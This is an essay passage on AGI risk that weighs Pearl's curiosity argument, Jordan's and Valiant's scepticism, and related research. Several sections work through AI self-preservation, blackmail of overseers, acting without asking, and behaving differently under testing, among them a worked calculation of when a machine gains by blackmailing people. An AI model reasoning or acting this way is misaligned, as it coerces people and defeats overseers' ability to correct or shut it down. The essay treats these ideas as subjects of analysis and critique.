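The comparison with monkeys is also doubtful. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly take a mechanical puzzle apart without a food reward. Monkeys seem to have some curiosity and still didn't discover Maxwell's equations. This doesn't refute Pearl's claim that curiosity is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. It does remove his main evidence that curiosity makes the difference.

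### Does curiosity imply a drive for control?

Pearl's own theory supports his argument better than the example of the baby does. Nobody can tell coin models A and B apart by watching, but forcing X to be 1 shows which is right. A machine curious about causes therefore has to act on things, and one curious about people has reason to act on people.

But learning how to control something is different from controlling it. Researchers in a drug trial decide what patients take for a few months, with the patients' consent, and then the trial ends. Pearl's baby calms down once it learns that the green toys make a noise and the yellow ones don't, and it can go back to its pacifier. His other examples are people who sacrifice their children to end a drought, and a battered wife who hopes that a better dinner will make her husband less violent. He uses them to show how strong the need for control is.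 They also show that a false belief, or control over oneself, can satisfy that need, so a machine with the same need might be satisfied with much less than domination.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have separate measures for the two drives. One way to make an agent curious is to reward it for information gain, the amount by which a new observation changes its beliefs. This reward falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn. To make an agent seek control, they can reward it for "empowerment", a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. In a state s it is

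E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state of the world n steps later (or what the agent's sensors register of it), and I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions give about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the agent's actions to the later state. If the actions fully determine the later state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. Pearl spoke of an "illusion of empowerment" in the interview, but he did not refer to this definition.

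Take a robot that can turn a lamp on or off and can also signal to a person to raise or lower an arm.

| The person | The robot's empowerment |
|---|---|
| is absent | 1 bit |
| ignores the signal and flips the lamp half the time, at random | 0 bits |
| does what the robot signals 9 times in 10, and the opposite otherwise | about 1.53 bits |
| always does what the robot signals | 2 bits |

The last two rows fit the robot baby well. A robot that maximises empowerment gains almost half a bit by making a mostly helpful person completely obedient, whether the person obeys from kindness or from fear of blackmail. In the second row the robot would be better off without the person, which is how a drive for control could lead to killing, although a dead person is still worth less to the robot than an obedient one.

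Pearl's second premise is therefore true of machines that maximise empowerment, and doubtful for machines that seek only information. Nobody has to build the first kind. Designers could instead reward a machine for increasing people's empowerment, the number of things they can bring about, so blackmail would count against it. But machines that seek only information are not harmless. Pearl says that the urge has to last because the environment may change, and people never stop changing. Such a machine might experiment on us indefinitely and without scruples, even if it did not try to rule us.

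### Control as a means to other goals

Harris asked Pearl why some people close to the field, perhaps including Yann LeCun, believe that a machine could not form goals we did not anticipate. LeCun, a founder of deep learning and for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a related view with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish, they said, because evolution favoured it in our ancestors, and machines, which did not evolve, would lack it unless somebody put it there.

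Pearl replied to Harris that any intelligent system has to play with its environment, and that nothing would stop it from playing with us. This repeats his premises without answering LeCun's point. Pearl wants to understand himself by building a machine that works as he does, and such a machine might well inherit our desire for control. But most companies want software that does a job, and they have no obvious reason to build in a baby's restlessness.

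But an older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any such appetite. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it under the name "instrumental convergence". A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, has more resources and can prevent others from changing its goal, so a capable machine may adopt these as sub-goals. Even a machine whose only goal is to get bananas would benefit from controlling the people who hand them out, so leaving out curiosity, as Pearl imagines we might, would not make it safe.

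Hinton still uses this argument. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported his warning that an AI might derive sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody had bad intentions. Hinton reasoned that today's systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not with our well-being.

A machine has reason to pursue a sub-goal only if doing so makes its main goal more likely to be achieved. Suppose that a machine gets its task done 95 percent of the time by asking people for help, and that blackmail would raise this to 99 percent unless somebody found out and switched it off. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, blackmail gets the task done only about 89 percent of the time, so the machine does better to ask. If the chance is 1 percent, blackmail gets it done about 98 percent of the time. The break-even point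 is a chance of discovery of about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why honest behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal will behave. The argument also assumes that the machine puts no value on honesty for its own sake.

People who accept instrumental convergence draw very different conclusions from it. Pearl says only that people could lose control of AI, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long studied this danger, holds in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI will lead to an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade.

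### Can people put limits on a curious machine?

Engineers already limit exploration by letting an agent make its mistakes in a simulation, restricting its actions, or having it learn as much as it can while keeping its expected harm below a set level. An agent that solves this last problem correctly has no incentive to exceed the limit, because the limit is part of the problem. But someone has to define harm beforehand, and few engineers would think to include harms such as an agent telling a man's wife what he thinks.

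Russell's proposal is meant to avoid the need for such a list. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and she knows what she wants, the action goes ahead only if it is good for her, which is worth 7 on average. So the machine has a reason to let her switch it off.

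The machine's reason to ask disappears if it becomes certain, because acting and asking are then worth the same. The reason also weakens if the machine thinks that people make mistakes. If it thinks its owner decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 7 − 10e. When e is above 0.3, this is less than the 4 that acting without asking is worth, so the machine would go ahead without asking.

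When Harris described this proposal, Pearl called it "a nice frame" but saw nothing to prevent the new species from getting round such guidelines and playing anyway. He seems to picture guidelines as rules for a creature that already has its own desires. In Russell's design, the machine has no desire of its own that would lead it to bypass them. It would be curious only because its owner's answers help it serve her, which is why asking her is worth 3 more than acting without her. Pearl's objection depends on whether general intelligence requires curiosity as a drive in its own right. If it does, he is right that the drive could override the guidelines.

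Pearl is more convincing when he says that he can't imagine an architecture that assures alignment with our survival. Russell's scheme describes the objective a machine should have, but developers would still need a way to make sure that a trained network has it. Pearl's own behaviour also gives little reason to trust researchers to restrain themselves. He told Harris that the danger would not make him stop working on AI, because he is curious.

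Russell, who also did research on Bayesian networks in the 1990s, is the most prominent person with that background to share Pearl's worry. In an interview with the Indian journalist Amitabh Sinha (*75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*), he said that an AI we couldn't control would be in conflict with us and would beat us as easily as a chess program beats him. He also thought the current effort to build AGI had about a 75 percent chance of failing because of technical limitations, and he found the prospect of someone overcoming them scarier. Like Pearl, he doubts the current approach and fears what a better one would lead to.

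The evidence about others from this tradition is weaker. Horvitz and Geffner both signed the May statement, but it doesn't specify a cause of extinction, so either of them could have been thinking of misuse by people rather than a machine that escapes control.

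## Michael I. Jordan's case against AGI as a goal

Pearl wants to build a machine that thinks as he does, though he is afraid of what it might do. Jordan wouldn't start that project even if it could succeed. He also thinks arguments about whether such a machine would save or destroy us draw attention away from the computer systems that already help and harm people.

### The ultrasound scan

Jordan opened his April 2018 Medium essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, with a story from about fourteen years earlier. A scan during his wife's pregnancy showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the condition, but it carried a 1 in 300 risk of killing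 the fetus.

Jordan found that the 1 in 20 figure came from British researchers, who had established the link a decade earlier on a machine with a lower resolution than the hospital's. He suspected that the hospital's new machine was showing specks the older one had missed. The geneticist said this explained why diagnoses had increased when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy. Jordan estimated that thousands of people around the world had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly because their parents chose the test.

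Invented figures show how the error works. Suppose that 200 of every 100,000 fetuses have Down syndrome, and that the old machine shows spots in 100 of those and in 1,900 healthy fetuses. A woman whose scan shows spots faces a risk of 100 in 2,000, or 1 in 20. If the new machine also shows harmless specks in another 8,000 healthy fetuses, the risk falls to about 1 in 100. But the geneticist will keep quoting 1 in 20, because nothing records which machine and year the number came from.

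Jordan drew a distinction from this between three things that people call AI:

- Human-imitative AI is the aim of the 1950s, a machine that thinks as people do.
- Intelligence augmentation uses data and computation to extend what people can do, as a search engine or a translation program does.
- Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computers, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer and more useful. A medical system that kept track of where its statistics came from would be an example.

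He argued that success at the first is neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two. For example, he expected a safe network of self-driving cars to look more like air-traffic control than like a crowd of artificial human drivers. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), which promotes computing research in the United States, repeated his warning that the public debate can blind people to the full range of all three. The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz wrote in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (Grosz, 2019) that the most important part of his article was its call for an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed.

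The story supports "not sufficient" well. A brilliant machine in the geneticist's place would have given the same wrong advice if nobody had told it that the equipment had changed. The story supports "not necessary" less well, because Jordan caught the mistake by thinking harder than the people around him, and a system that could do the same for every patient would also have prevented the harm.

### The race to match people

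In December 2021 Jordan and six co-authors criticised the leading laboratories more broadly in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). The paper identified three commitments behind the laboratories' mission statements: competition with people, autonomy from them, and centralised control over money and decisions. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

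Their case against machines that compete with people is economic. A machine far worse than people at a job replaces nobody, and one far better brings large gains. The worst range is near human level, where firms replace workers but gain little. If software does a clerk's work for $95 a day and the clerk costs $100, the firm saves $5 and the clerk loses the job. At $10 a day the firm saves $90, which could pay for lower prices or a generous settlement. Developers who try to match people job by job are therefore aiming at the least productive range. They cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality since the 1970s, but concede that this automation did not use the tools now called AI. They also say little about a laboratory that moves quickly past parity.

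On autonomy, Jordan and his co-authors argue that people solve problems through language, institutions and shared memory, so intelligence belongs largely to groups. They add that a machine pursuing a goal by itself is more exposed to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimises it hard. They prefer limited systems with people closely involved. They give credit to Russell's proposal but point out that a machine that has to keep asking people what they want is no longer very autonomous.

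They think centralisation follows from the other two. They compare the ratio of money to people in OpenAI's work on GPT-3, which had $1 billion from Microsoft and a staff of about 150, with that of the Soviet planning agency in 1975. In their view, both futures that the laboratories describe are also centralised, because each gives a few people power over everyone else. In the hopeful one, a small group builds AGI and everyone benefits, and in the frightening one, a small group must keep tight control of AGI or risk catastrophe.

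This is a reason to distrust the remedy, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger exists. Siddarth and colleagues come close to agreeing that it does. They complain that the laboratories call for powerful autonomous machines while naming them as the main source of long-term risk. A laboratory could answer this charge of inconsistency by not building the machines. Siddarth and colleagues also say they disagree among themselves on many things, so Jordan may not hold every view in the paper.

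### Two feeding places

Jordan proposes an alternative to AGI in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025). He describes a large language model as a product of the billions of people who wrote its training text, and says it therefore resembles a culture at least as much as a person. He wants engineers to combine computing with statistics and economics, particularly mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome.

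His simplest example is a mouse that has learned that the left branch of a maze has twice as much food as the right. To maximise its chance of food, it should go left every time, but real mice go left about two times in three, and people in similar situations often do the same. Psychologists call this probability matching and have tended to treat it as a mistake.

The best choice changes when many animals share the food. Suppose 300 ducks feed on a lake with 200 kilos of grain on one side and 100 on the other. If every duck does what is best for a lone duck, they all go to the richer side, each gets two thirds of a kilo, and 100 kilos go uneaten. If each duck picks a side at random, with odds of two to one in favor of the richer side, about 200 go there and 100 go to the other. Each gets about a kilo, and hardly any duck could gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.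 The ducks can reach it without a leader or any communication. In the Thriving on Overload podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI, humble genius* (2025), Jordan contrasted this with a central planner who tells each duck where to go, which he called the Soviet Union. He also admitted that choosing at random in proportion to the odds would be "kind of dumb" in a casino, where the other gamblers don't use up your winnings.

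A test of one duck alone on a lake would score the better rule as worse. For the same reason, Jordan objects to measuring AI by how well one machine does on its own. The example shows that nobody can say which action is intelligent without knowing who else is acting. It does not show that general intelligence is impossible or useless, because a single clever machine that knew about the other ducks could also work out the two-to-one rule.

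### A market with three layers

The second example, which Jordan developed with Alireza Fallah and others, concerns the sale of personal data. A platform provides a service, such as payments or credit, and uses data from its users to improve it, which benefits both sides. But fees often don't cover the platform's costs, so it also sells the data to third parties for market research. Users then lose privacy to strangers and get nothing new in return, so some of them will leave.

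The platform can win them back by promising to add a stated amount of random noise to the data before selling it, so that buyers can still see broad patterns but learn less about any one person. Users will compare platforms and prefer more noise. More users mean more data and a better service, but buyers pay less for noisier data. With invented numbers, a platform's choice might look like this:

| Noise added | Users who stay | Price per user's data | Revenue from sales |
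|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | $10 | $400 |
| some | 80 | $6 | $480 |
| a lot | 90 | $2 | $180 |

This platform would choose some noise without any law requiring it. If buyers offered $13 for clean data, though, it would earn $520 by adding none, and half of the 80 users would leave. A regulator could add up the benefits to users, platforms and buyers in each case and decide whether to require a minimum level of privacy. The real model is harder because several platforms compete and everyone anticipates what the others will do. Jordan treats it as a Stackelberg game, in which some players move first and allow for how the others will respond, and looks for its equilibrium.

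Jordan uses markets like this one to argue against the idea of a superintelligence that knows everything. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something the other doesn't. A worker knows how hard he intends to work, for example, and a traveller knows how badly she needs the flight. Both have reasons to hide what they know or lie about it, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. The usual remedy is to offer a menu of options. An airline sells several classes at different prices, and passengers reveal something about themselves by choosing.

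This is a good argument against central planning by computer, but a much weaker one against the danger of AI, because a machine could outmaneuver people without knowing everything. It may only need to know more than they do about the matter at hand. In that case the machine holds the private information, and its overseers are in the airline's position.

### Correcting a model that is sure and wrong

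Jordan's third example is about the errors of large models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced about 200 million predicted structures. Jordan admires the program, and he and colleagues used its predictions to study whether proteins with loose, fluctuating strands are more often phosphorylated, that is, carry a chemical tag that cells use to switch proteins on and off. There were too few laboratory-measured structures to answer the question. The predicted structures gave a very precise estimate, but it was far from the true value, Jordan said on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, 2026). AlphaFold's training data probably included few proteins of that kind.

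Their remedy was prediction-powered inference. Say that we want the average of some quantity Y. We have a model f that predicts Y from other facts X, a large number N of cases with predictions only, and a small number n of cases where somebody has also measured the truth. The estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

where X̃ⱼ are the facts about the unlabelled cases, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ belong to the labelled ones. The first term is the average prediction. The second is the average error, truth minus prediction, and it cancels the model's bias.

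Suppose that a model answers yes or no on a million cases and says yes in 70 percent of them. On 400 cases that people have checked, it wrongly said yes in 32 and was right about the others, so the average error is −32/400, or −0.08. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. The usual 95 percent margins show what we gain:

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A million predictions, uncorrected | 0.70 | ± 0.001 |
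| The 400 checked cases alone | about 0.62 | ± 0.05 |
| Both together | 0.62 | ± 0.03 |

The first row is the dangerous one because its answer is wrong but looks certain. If the model f is poor, its errors vary more and the margin of error grows, but the method's estimate is still right on average, as long as the checked cases come from the same population as the unchecked ones. The method doesn't require anyone to examine the model's internals or decide whether it understands proteins.

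The method needs some ground truth, which limits its use in the wider argument. Predictions about human extinction can't be corrected this way, however many there are, because there are no observed cases to check them against. Jordan could fairly raise this against people who estimate the risk of catastrophe to the nearest percent, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure the risk is close to zero.

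### "Whether it's even true or not"

Jordan's language about catastrophe has been harsh for years and was scathing by 2026. He described the debate as a choice of "hype or hysteria", in which AI will either bring plenty or "destroy or enslave the human species". He called AGI a vague goal with a "whiff of Frankenstein". On Machine Learning Street Talk he called it "a PR term". When the interviewer said Hinton and Russell's picture of self-improving, independent AI was a little like science fiction, Jordan answered, "Very science fiction." He also dismissed the idea that people could fuse many brain-like systems into something with incalculable powers: "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it."

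That sentence is about priorities. His main reason is the effect on people of 20 or 25, who want to build useful things and hear from famous scientists that the work is likely to wipe out humanity, or that superintelligence will soon leave them with nothing to do. He finds this demoralising and thinks it hides many good human-scale projects. His second reason is that people who make either prediction leave out economics. He said he worried more about relations between labour and capital than about AI "deciding to take over". Jordan offered no data on whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns.

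But priorities must depend partly on the facts. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and some programme of work could cut that chance by a tenth, the programme would save about eight million lives on average (0.1 percent of eight billion). If the danger were real, Jordan would be right to ignore it only if such work achieved nothing or had enormous downsides. Making a generation of engineers sad is a real harm, but a much smaller one. He could say that nobody knows how to do useful work on the problem, which may be what he means by science fiction. He would then need to explain why research on limits and oversight, some of which his co-authors praised in 2021, doesn't count.

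He has also discussed how likely some outcomes are, but has never given a number. In a 2021 profile in The Institute, a magazine for engineers, he said that computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". In 2025 he told Thriving on Overload that people would not tolerate computers telling them what to do and would stay in control "for quite a while". In the May 2026 interview, he said of robots taking over, "I don't think that's gonna happen."

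He offers little support for these forecasts. After the last one, he said that there is too much good in human nature and in what people create, which is a reason to want people to stay in charge but little evidence that they will. His claim that people will refuse to take orders from computers is a better argument, since users do abandon products that annoy them. But it assumes that people will notice what is happening and be able to stop it. They may not notice if a company hands decisions to software one at a time because each step saves money. Jordan himself fears that a few firms will acquire immense power, and people may find it hard to refuse a system that such a firm owns.

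Jordan's most specific argument concerns self-improvement. He said he has worked with recursive and improving algorithms and doesn't see them getting out of control like a virus. His expertise gives this view some weight, but his experience is with algorithms that improve at a task somebody has chosen, such as predicting delays in a supply chain. Those differ from a system that does research on its own successors.

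### Can we measure what we can't define?

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who shares Jordan's background in statistics, gives a fuller version of the claim that AGI is meaningless in *The Atomic Human* (2024). He argues that general intelligence is an ill-formed idea, and compares an artificial general intelligence to an artificial general vehicle. A bicycle is best for getting to the station and an aeroplane for getting to Kenya, so "the best vehicle" means nothing unless the journey is specified. In his view, intelligence likewise always depends on how well an agent fits its task and circumstances.

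Siddarth and colleagues give a technical version of the argument. Computer scientists have shown that one universal machine can carry out any computation, given unlimited time. When time is limited, no design is best at everything, because different designs can be vastly better at different tasks. This is why engineers now build special chips for neural networks.

Both arguments work against a single scale for ranking all minds, and against forecasts that give a year for AGI without saying what would count as AGI, but not against a list of abilities. Anyone can measure the top speeds, ranges and payloads of Lawrence's vehicles, and a firm that owns bicycles, lorries and aeroplanes can get to most places. Testers likewise don't need a theory of intelligence to find out whether a system can break into a bank's network, write a persuasive scam or copy itself to another computer. A machine can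 be dangerous without being the best at everything, or even general in any interesting sense.

Jordan should be sympathetic to this reply, because he works the same way. He told Thriving on Overload that learning can be defined as improvement on certain tasks, but he was much less happy trying to define intelligence. When Machine Learning Street Talk asked whether AlphaFold understands proteins, he recalled the system Amazon used to predict deliveries around 2000 and said "Who cares?" about whether it understood transport. In his view, the predictions only have to be good enough to plan with. The same reasoning applies to harm, since a system that can take control of a power grid is a problem for the grid's operators whether or not it is intelligent.

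Jordan could object that tests mislead, and he would have a point. A score on exam questions is a bit like the uncorrected average of 0.70, in that it may be very precise but wrong about the cases that matter, which are often new. The sensible response is to check performance on real tasks and correct the estimate, as he does with proteins. For the catastrophe formula, this suggests replacing the probability of "AGI by some date" with the probability of particular dangerous abilities by that date, which people could check.

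### Rare disasters and autopilots

Jordan wants AI to become an engineering field like chemical or electrical engineering. Mature engineering fields spend a lot of effort on disasters that have rarely or never happened. Nuclear plant designers, for example, list the ways a core could overheat, estimate how often each pump and valve fails, and combine the figures. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and independently, both fail together once in a million. But if a flood that disables both happens once in 10,000 attempts, the flood accounts for nearly all the risk, so the designers move one pump to higher ground. AI could have a similar problem, because thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, and they would lack the variety that keeps Jordan's markets and ducks safe.

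Jordan could answer that these engineers know how often their parts fail and have equations for how the parts interact. He says that AI has no counterpart to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and that "we are winging it". That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the danger, but hardly a reason to think about the danger less. In 2026 he remarked that chemical engineers who simply threw ingredients together would get a lot of explosions. Nobody would advise a firm that worked that way to stop thinking about explosions.

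Jordan's own research suggests one practical measure. Suppose that a drug will earn a company $1 billion if a regulator approves it, that a useless drug passes the trial 5 percent of the time, and that the trial costs $20 million. Submitting a useless drug brings in $50 million on average, so the company expects to profit. If the regulator raises the company's stake to $60 million, the company expects a loss, and only companies that believe in their drug will apply. Jordan and his colleagues design menus of such stakes and payoffs, and he proposes them for self-driving vehicles, where the manufacturer also knows more than the regulator. The menus might suit developers of powerful AI too, but no company could put up a stake that matched the loss in a catastrophe, so regulators would also need rules that don't rely on payment.

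Jordan's favourite comparison is with aviation. When the interviewer on Machine Learning Street Talk said that autonomous software acting without direct human supervision carries real risks, Jordan answered "Yes and no" and pointed to aeroplanes. He said crashes were common when he was a child and are rare now, and he credited autopilots, with a human who can step in when necessary. The interviewer objected that flying from A to B is a well-specified problem. Jordan only partly agreed, because the weather changes and people do stupid things, but he acknowledged that there is more room in the air than on a road.

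The comparison is a fair argument for combining people with machines, and it usefully counters the idea that automation always reduces safety. But autopilots were only part of the reason flying became safer. Engines, radar, warning systems and crew training improved over the same decades. Aviation became safe largely because people in it thought about disaster all the time and investigated every serious crash to find its cause.

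The combination of human and machine can also fail. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet switched itself off over the Atlantic when ice blocked the speed sensors. The surprised crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. In 2018 and 2019 an automatic system on two Boeing 737 MAX jets, acting on faulty sensor data, kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Both jets crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots in all three crashes were there to step in, as Jordan recommends, but they did not know enough about what the automation was doing.

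Even so, the Boeing system followed a simple rule, and a pilot who knew the right switches could cut its power. An autopilot has no plans and gains nothing by staying on. Hinton and Russell worry about machines that have plans and would gain something by staying on, and aviation has had no such machine. Jordan's comparison assumes that the human can always take back the controls, and he and Russell would have to argue about that assumption.

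## Leslie Valiant's account of machines that can be educated

Valiant also assumes that people can stay in control, and says outright that computers will take over only if we let them. But he disagrees with Jordan about the goal. He would like machines to have the ability he thinks made human civilisation possible, and he sees no reason in principle why they can't. His confidence depends on the belief that we understand how machines learn, and the best evidence that we do is his own 1984 theory.

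### What the theory of learning guarantees

Take a finite set H of candidate rules for sorting cases into yes and no, and assume that one of them is correct. The learner sees m random examples with the right answers and picks any rule that fits them all. It may be unlucky and pick a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance to δ or less, it is enough to have

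m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

If H contains 2^20 rules, a little over a million, and ε and δ are both 0.05, then m must be at least 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. With 95 percent probability, the learner's rule will be right on at least 95 percent of new cases. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples.

The formula gives the number of examples needed but not the computing time, which Valiant considers the harder limit. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible rules, one for each key. By the formula, 1,835 examples would be enough to learn it, but no computer can try all 2^128 keys, and nobody knows a good shortcut. In April 2024 Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll, on the Mindscape episode *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, that cryptography is "the flip side of learning", because a good code has to be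 hard to learn.

Neural networks often need far fewer examples than the formula gives. For a network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each, it gives about 11 billion examples, yet image networks of that size work well after training on little more than a million pictures. This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives a number that is always enough, but it means the simple theory can't explain why deep learning works as well as it does.

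The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A program that misreads every X-ray taken with a portable machine, and no others, meets the 5 percent standard if those X-rays are 4 percent of the total. If the hospital then buys more portable machines and they come to take 40 percent of the X-rays, the error rate rises to 40 percent. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new cases don't come from the same source as the old ones. Much the same thing happened with the ultrasound machine in Jordan's story.

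Valiant told Carroll that the promise for any single case is "very weak", and that people should therefore be very careful about using AI where safety is critical.

### Educability instead of intelligence

In 2024 Valiant, in *The Importance of Being Educable*, proposed a broader ability as the thing that sets people apart from other species. He calls it educability, and it has three parts:

- learning from experience, which he defines as PAC learning
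- taking in explicit instruction, such as a recipe or a theory, and being able to use it at once
- chaining together what one has learned and been taught, perhaps years apart, and applying the result to the situation at hand

Instruction lets a student who attends thirty lectures on quantum mechanics use the results of experiments she never did. Other animals have some of these abilities, but Valiant theorizes that only humans fully combine all three.

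The chaining happens in what he calls the Mind's Eye, which is roughly working memory. It holds a "scene", a list of things and the relations between them. Suppose that in the scene Bob has insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. Someone who has learned that people avenge their friends can add the prediction that Sue will take revenge on Bob. They can then apply another rule to the updated scene. Planning works the same way, except that the person adds an action of their own and works out what would follow.

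Since learned rules are sometimes wrong, Valiant wanted a kind of logic that could tolerate errors. If two rules are each right 90 percent of the time, the conclusion from chaining them should be right at least 80 percent of the time, because at worst the errors add up. With ten such rules, the errors could add up to 100 percent, so there is no guarantee that the conclusion is ever right. To guarantee that a twenty-step plan works 90 percent of the time, each rule can be wrong in at most one case in 200. These guarantees assume that the scenes along the way still resemble the ones on which the rules were learned.

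Valiant prefers educability to "intelligence" because he can define it. On the podcast Remarkable People, in the episode *Leslie Valiant*, he recalled a report that 24 experts had defined intelligence in somewhat different ways, and noted that the A in SAT, the American college admissions test, once stood for "aptitude" and now officially stands for nothing. In 2025, on unSILOed's *The Ingredients That Make Up Human and Artificial Educability*, he said that calling someone intelligent was "almost like name-calling". In his view, AI made progress once researchers stopped pursuing intelligence and worked on learning from examples, which they could define and score. Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, expected the term AGI to be no more useful than "intelligence" had been. Like Lawrence, he rejected ranking minds on a single scale. His reason was that two minds that differ only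 in what they have been taught will be good at different things.

Educability does not yet have a test. Valiant suggested measuring how much someone learns in an hour from material that nobody could have known beforehand, but he told Remarkable People that no studies had been done. For now, a claim that a machine is or isn't educable is a judgment about how well the machine fits the definition.

Valiant thinks machines can become educable because he defines each part of educability as a computation that takes a feasible amount of time. He also accepts Alan Turing's thesis that machines can do whatever human minds do. In October 2024, in Harvard's *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?*, he said humans would ultimately be unable to claim they are fundamentally different from machines.

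### How far today's systems have got

Valiant told Remarkable People that ChatGPT met one of his three requirements, learning from examples. In his December 2024 paper, he made the same judgment about current AI in general. The New Yorker's *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a 2024 article about his book, gave another reason these systems fall short: developers train them once, at great expense, and they don't get much smarter afterwards.

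One out of three seems a harsh score. If someone types the rules of an invented card game into a chatbot, it will often play by them at once, which looks a lot like taking instruction. It normally forgets the game when the conversation ends, unless other software saves the rules and supplies them again. A person with a very poor memory and a good notebook would be in a similar position, and we would probably call that person educable to some degree.

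In 2024, Valiant told Carroll that it was very hard to prove that language models could reason, and quite likely that they couldn't. He has since conceded more. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) observes that most language models can now say whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, although they weren't trained on the answer. He presumes that they do this by chaining rules they learned separately, as people do. He also counts "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as an example of chaining.

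In 2026 Valiant complained that the theory of learning explains why language models write smooth prose, but that there is "no comparably principled basis" for trusting what the prose says. He proposes that software first tag each person or thing in the text with its role, so that in "Bob insulted Joe" Bob is marked as the insulter and Joe as the insulted. The rule about revenge then becomes a list of short combinations of tags, a kind of rule he showed in 1984 to be learnable. He has not tried this on a large model, and he says the idea needs experiments. The best support he offers is a laptop-scale study from 2008, which used a related method to predict missing words.

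### Valiant's case that AI is not an existential threat

The chapter on artificial educability in Valiant's 2024 book begins with a section headed "Fear of Technology" and ends with one headed "No Technological Singularity". A singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people lose track of them. In an interview about the book on the Mindscape podcast, he said that arguments for a singularity usually rest on "some sort of mysticism", the idea that machines will become superintelligent in a way we don't understand. He expects machines to get better at learning, reasoning and taking in theories, which he believes are the same processes people use and can be studied. He therefore sees AI as like any other dangerous science, such as drug development, where companies can't predict whether a new drug will be safe, so they test it thoroughly and sometimes still make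 mistakes.

Valiant told Remarkable People that mankind was a greater threat to its own survival than AI. He called it "absurd" to give control to a machine if we weren't sure what it would do to us, and said that a machine without control would do only things we understand. In the Harvard interview, he described AI as "just another powerful technology", which people can misuse. He said a computer's wish to rule would not be enough to bring about a takeover, which would come "only if we allow it to happen".

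Valiant's denial is narrower than it seems. He compares AI with chemistry and nuclear physics, and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement also listed AI alongside nuclear war. He could agree with its signers that AI might help people do terrible things, and still disagree with those who fear that machines will take over by themselves.

### Do we understand what the machines learn?

Smyth's reason for signing the March letter applies here too, since researchers understand the training process much better than what it produces. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, complexity theorists like Valiant, write the blog Computational Complexity, and its post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) makes the same point.

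In an example from Valiant's 2026 paper, a passage also mentions that Joan likes Bill. His tags record that Joan likes someone and that someone likes Joe, but not who likes whom, so his simple rule would wrongly predict that Joan will avenge Joe. He isn't worried about this, because the trained network will use some other function that has passed its tests. He writes that we "do not and cannot suppose" that the network learns exactly the formulas in his proof.

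That leaves testing, as with drugs. The learning formula also gives the number of trials needed. A finished system is a single rule, so ln|H| is zero and the formula reduces to m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). To be 95 percent sure that a system does something disastrous less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million trials without a disaster. A system used a million times a day could pass and still cause about one disaster a day. The trials must also come from the same source as real use. Unlike a drug, a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in one.

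### Capability without built-in wishes

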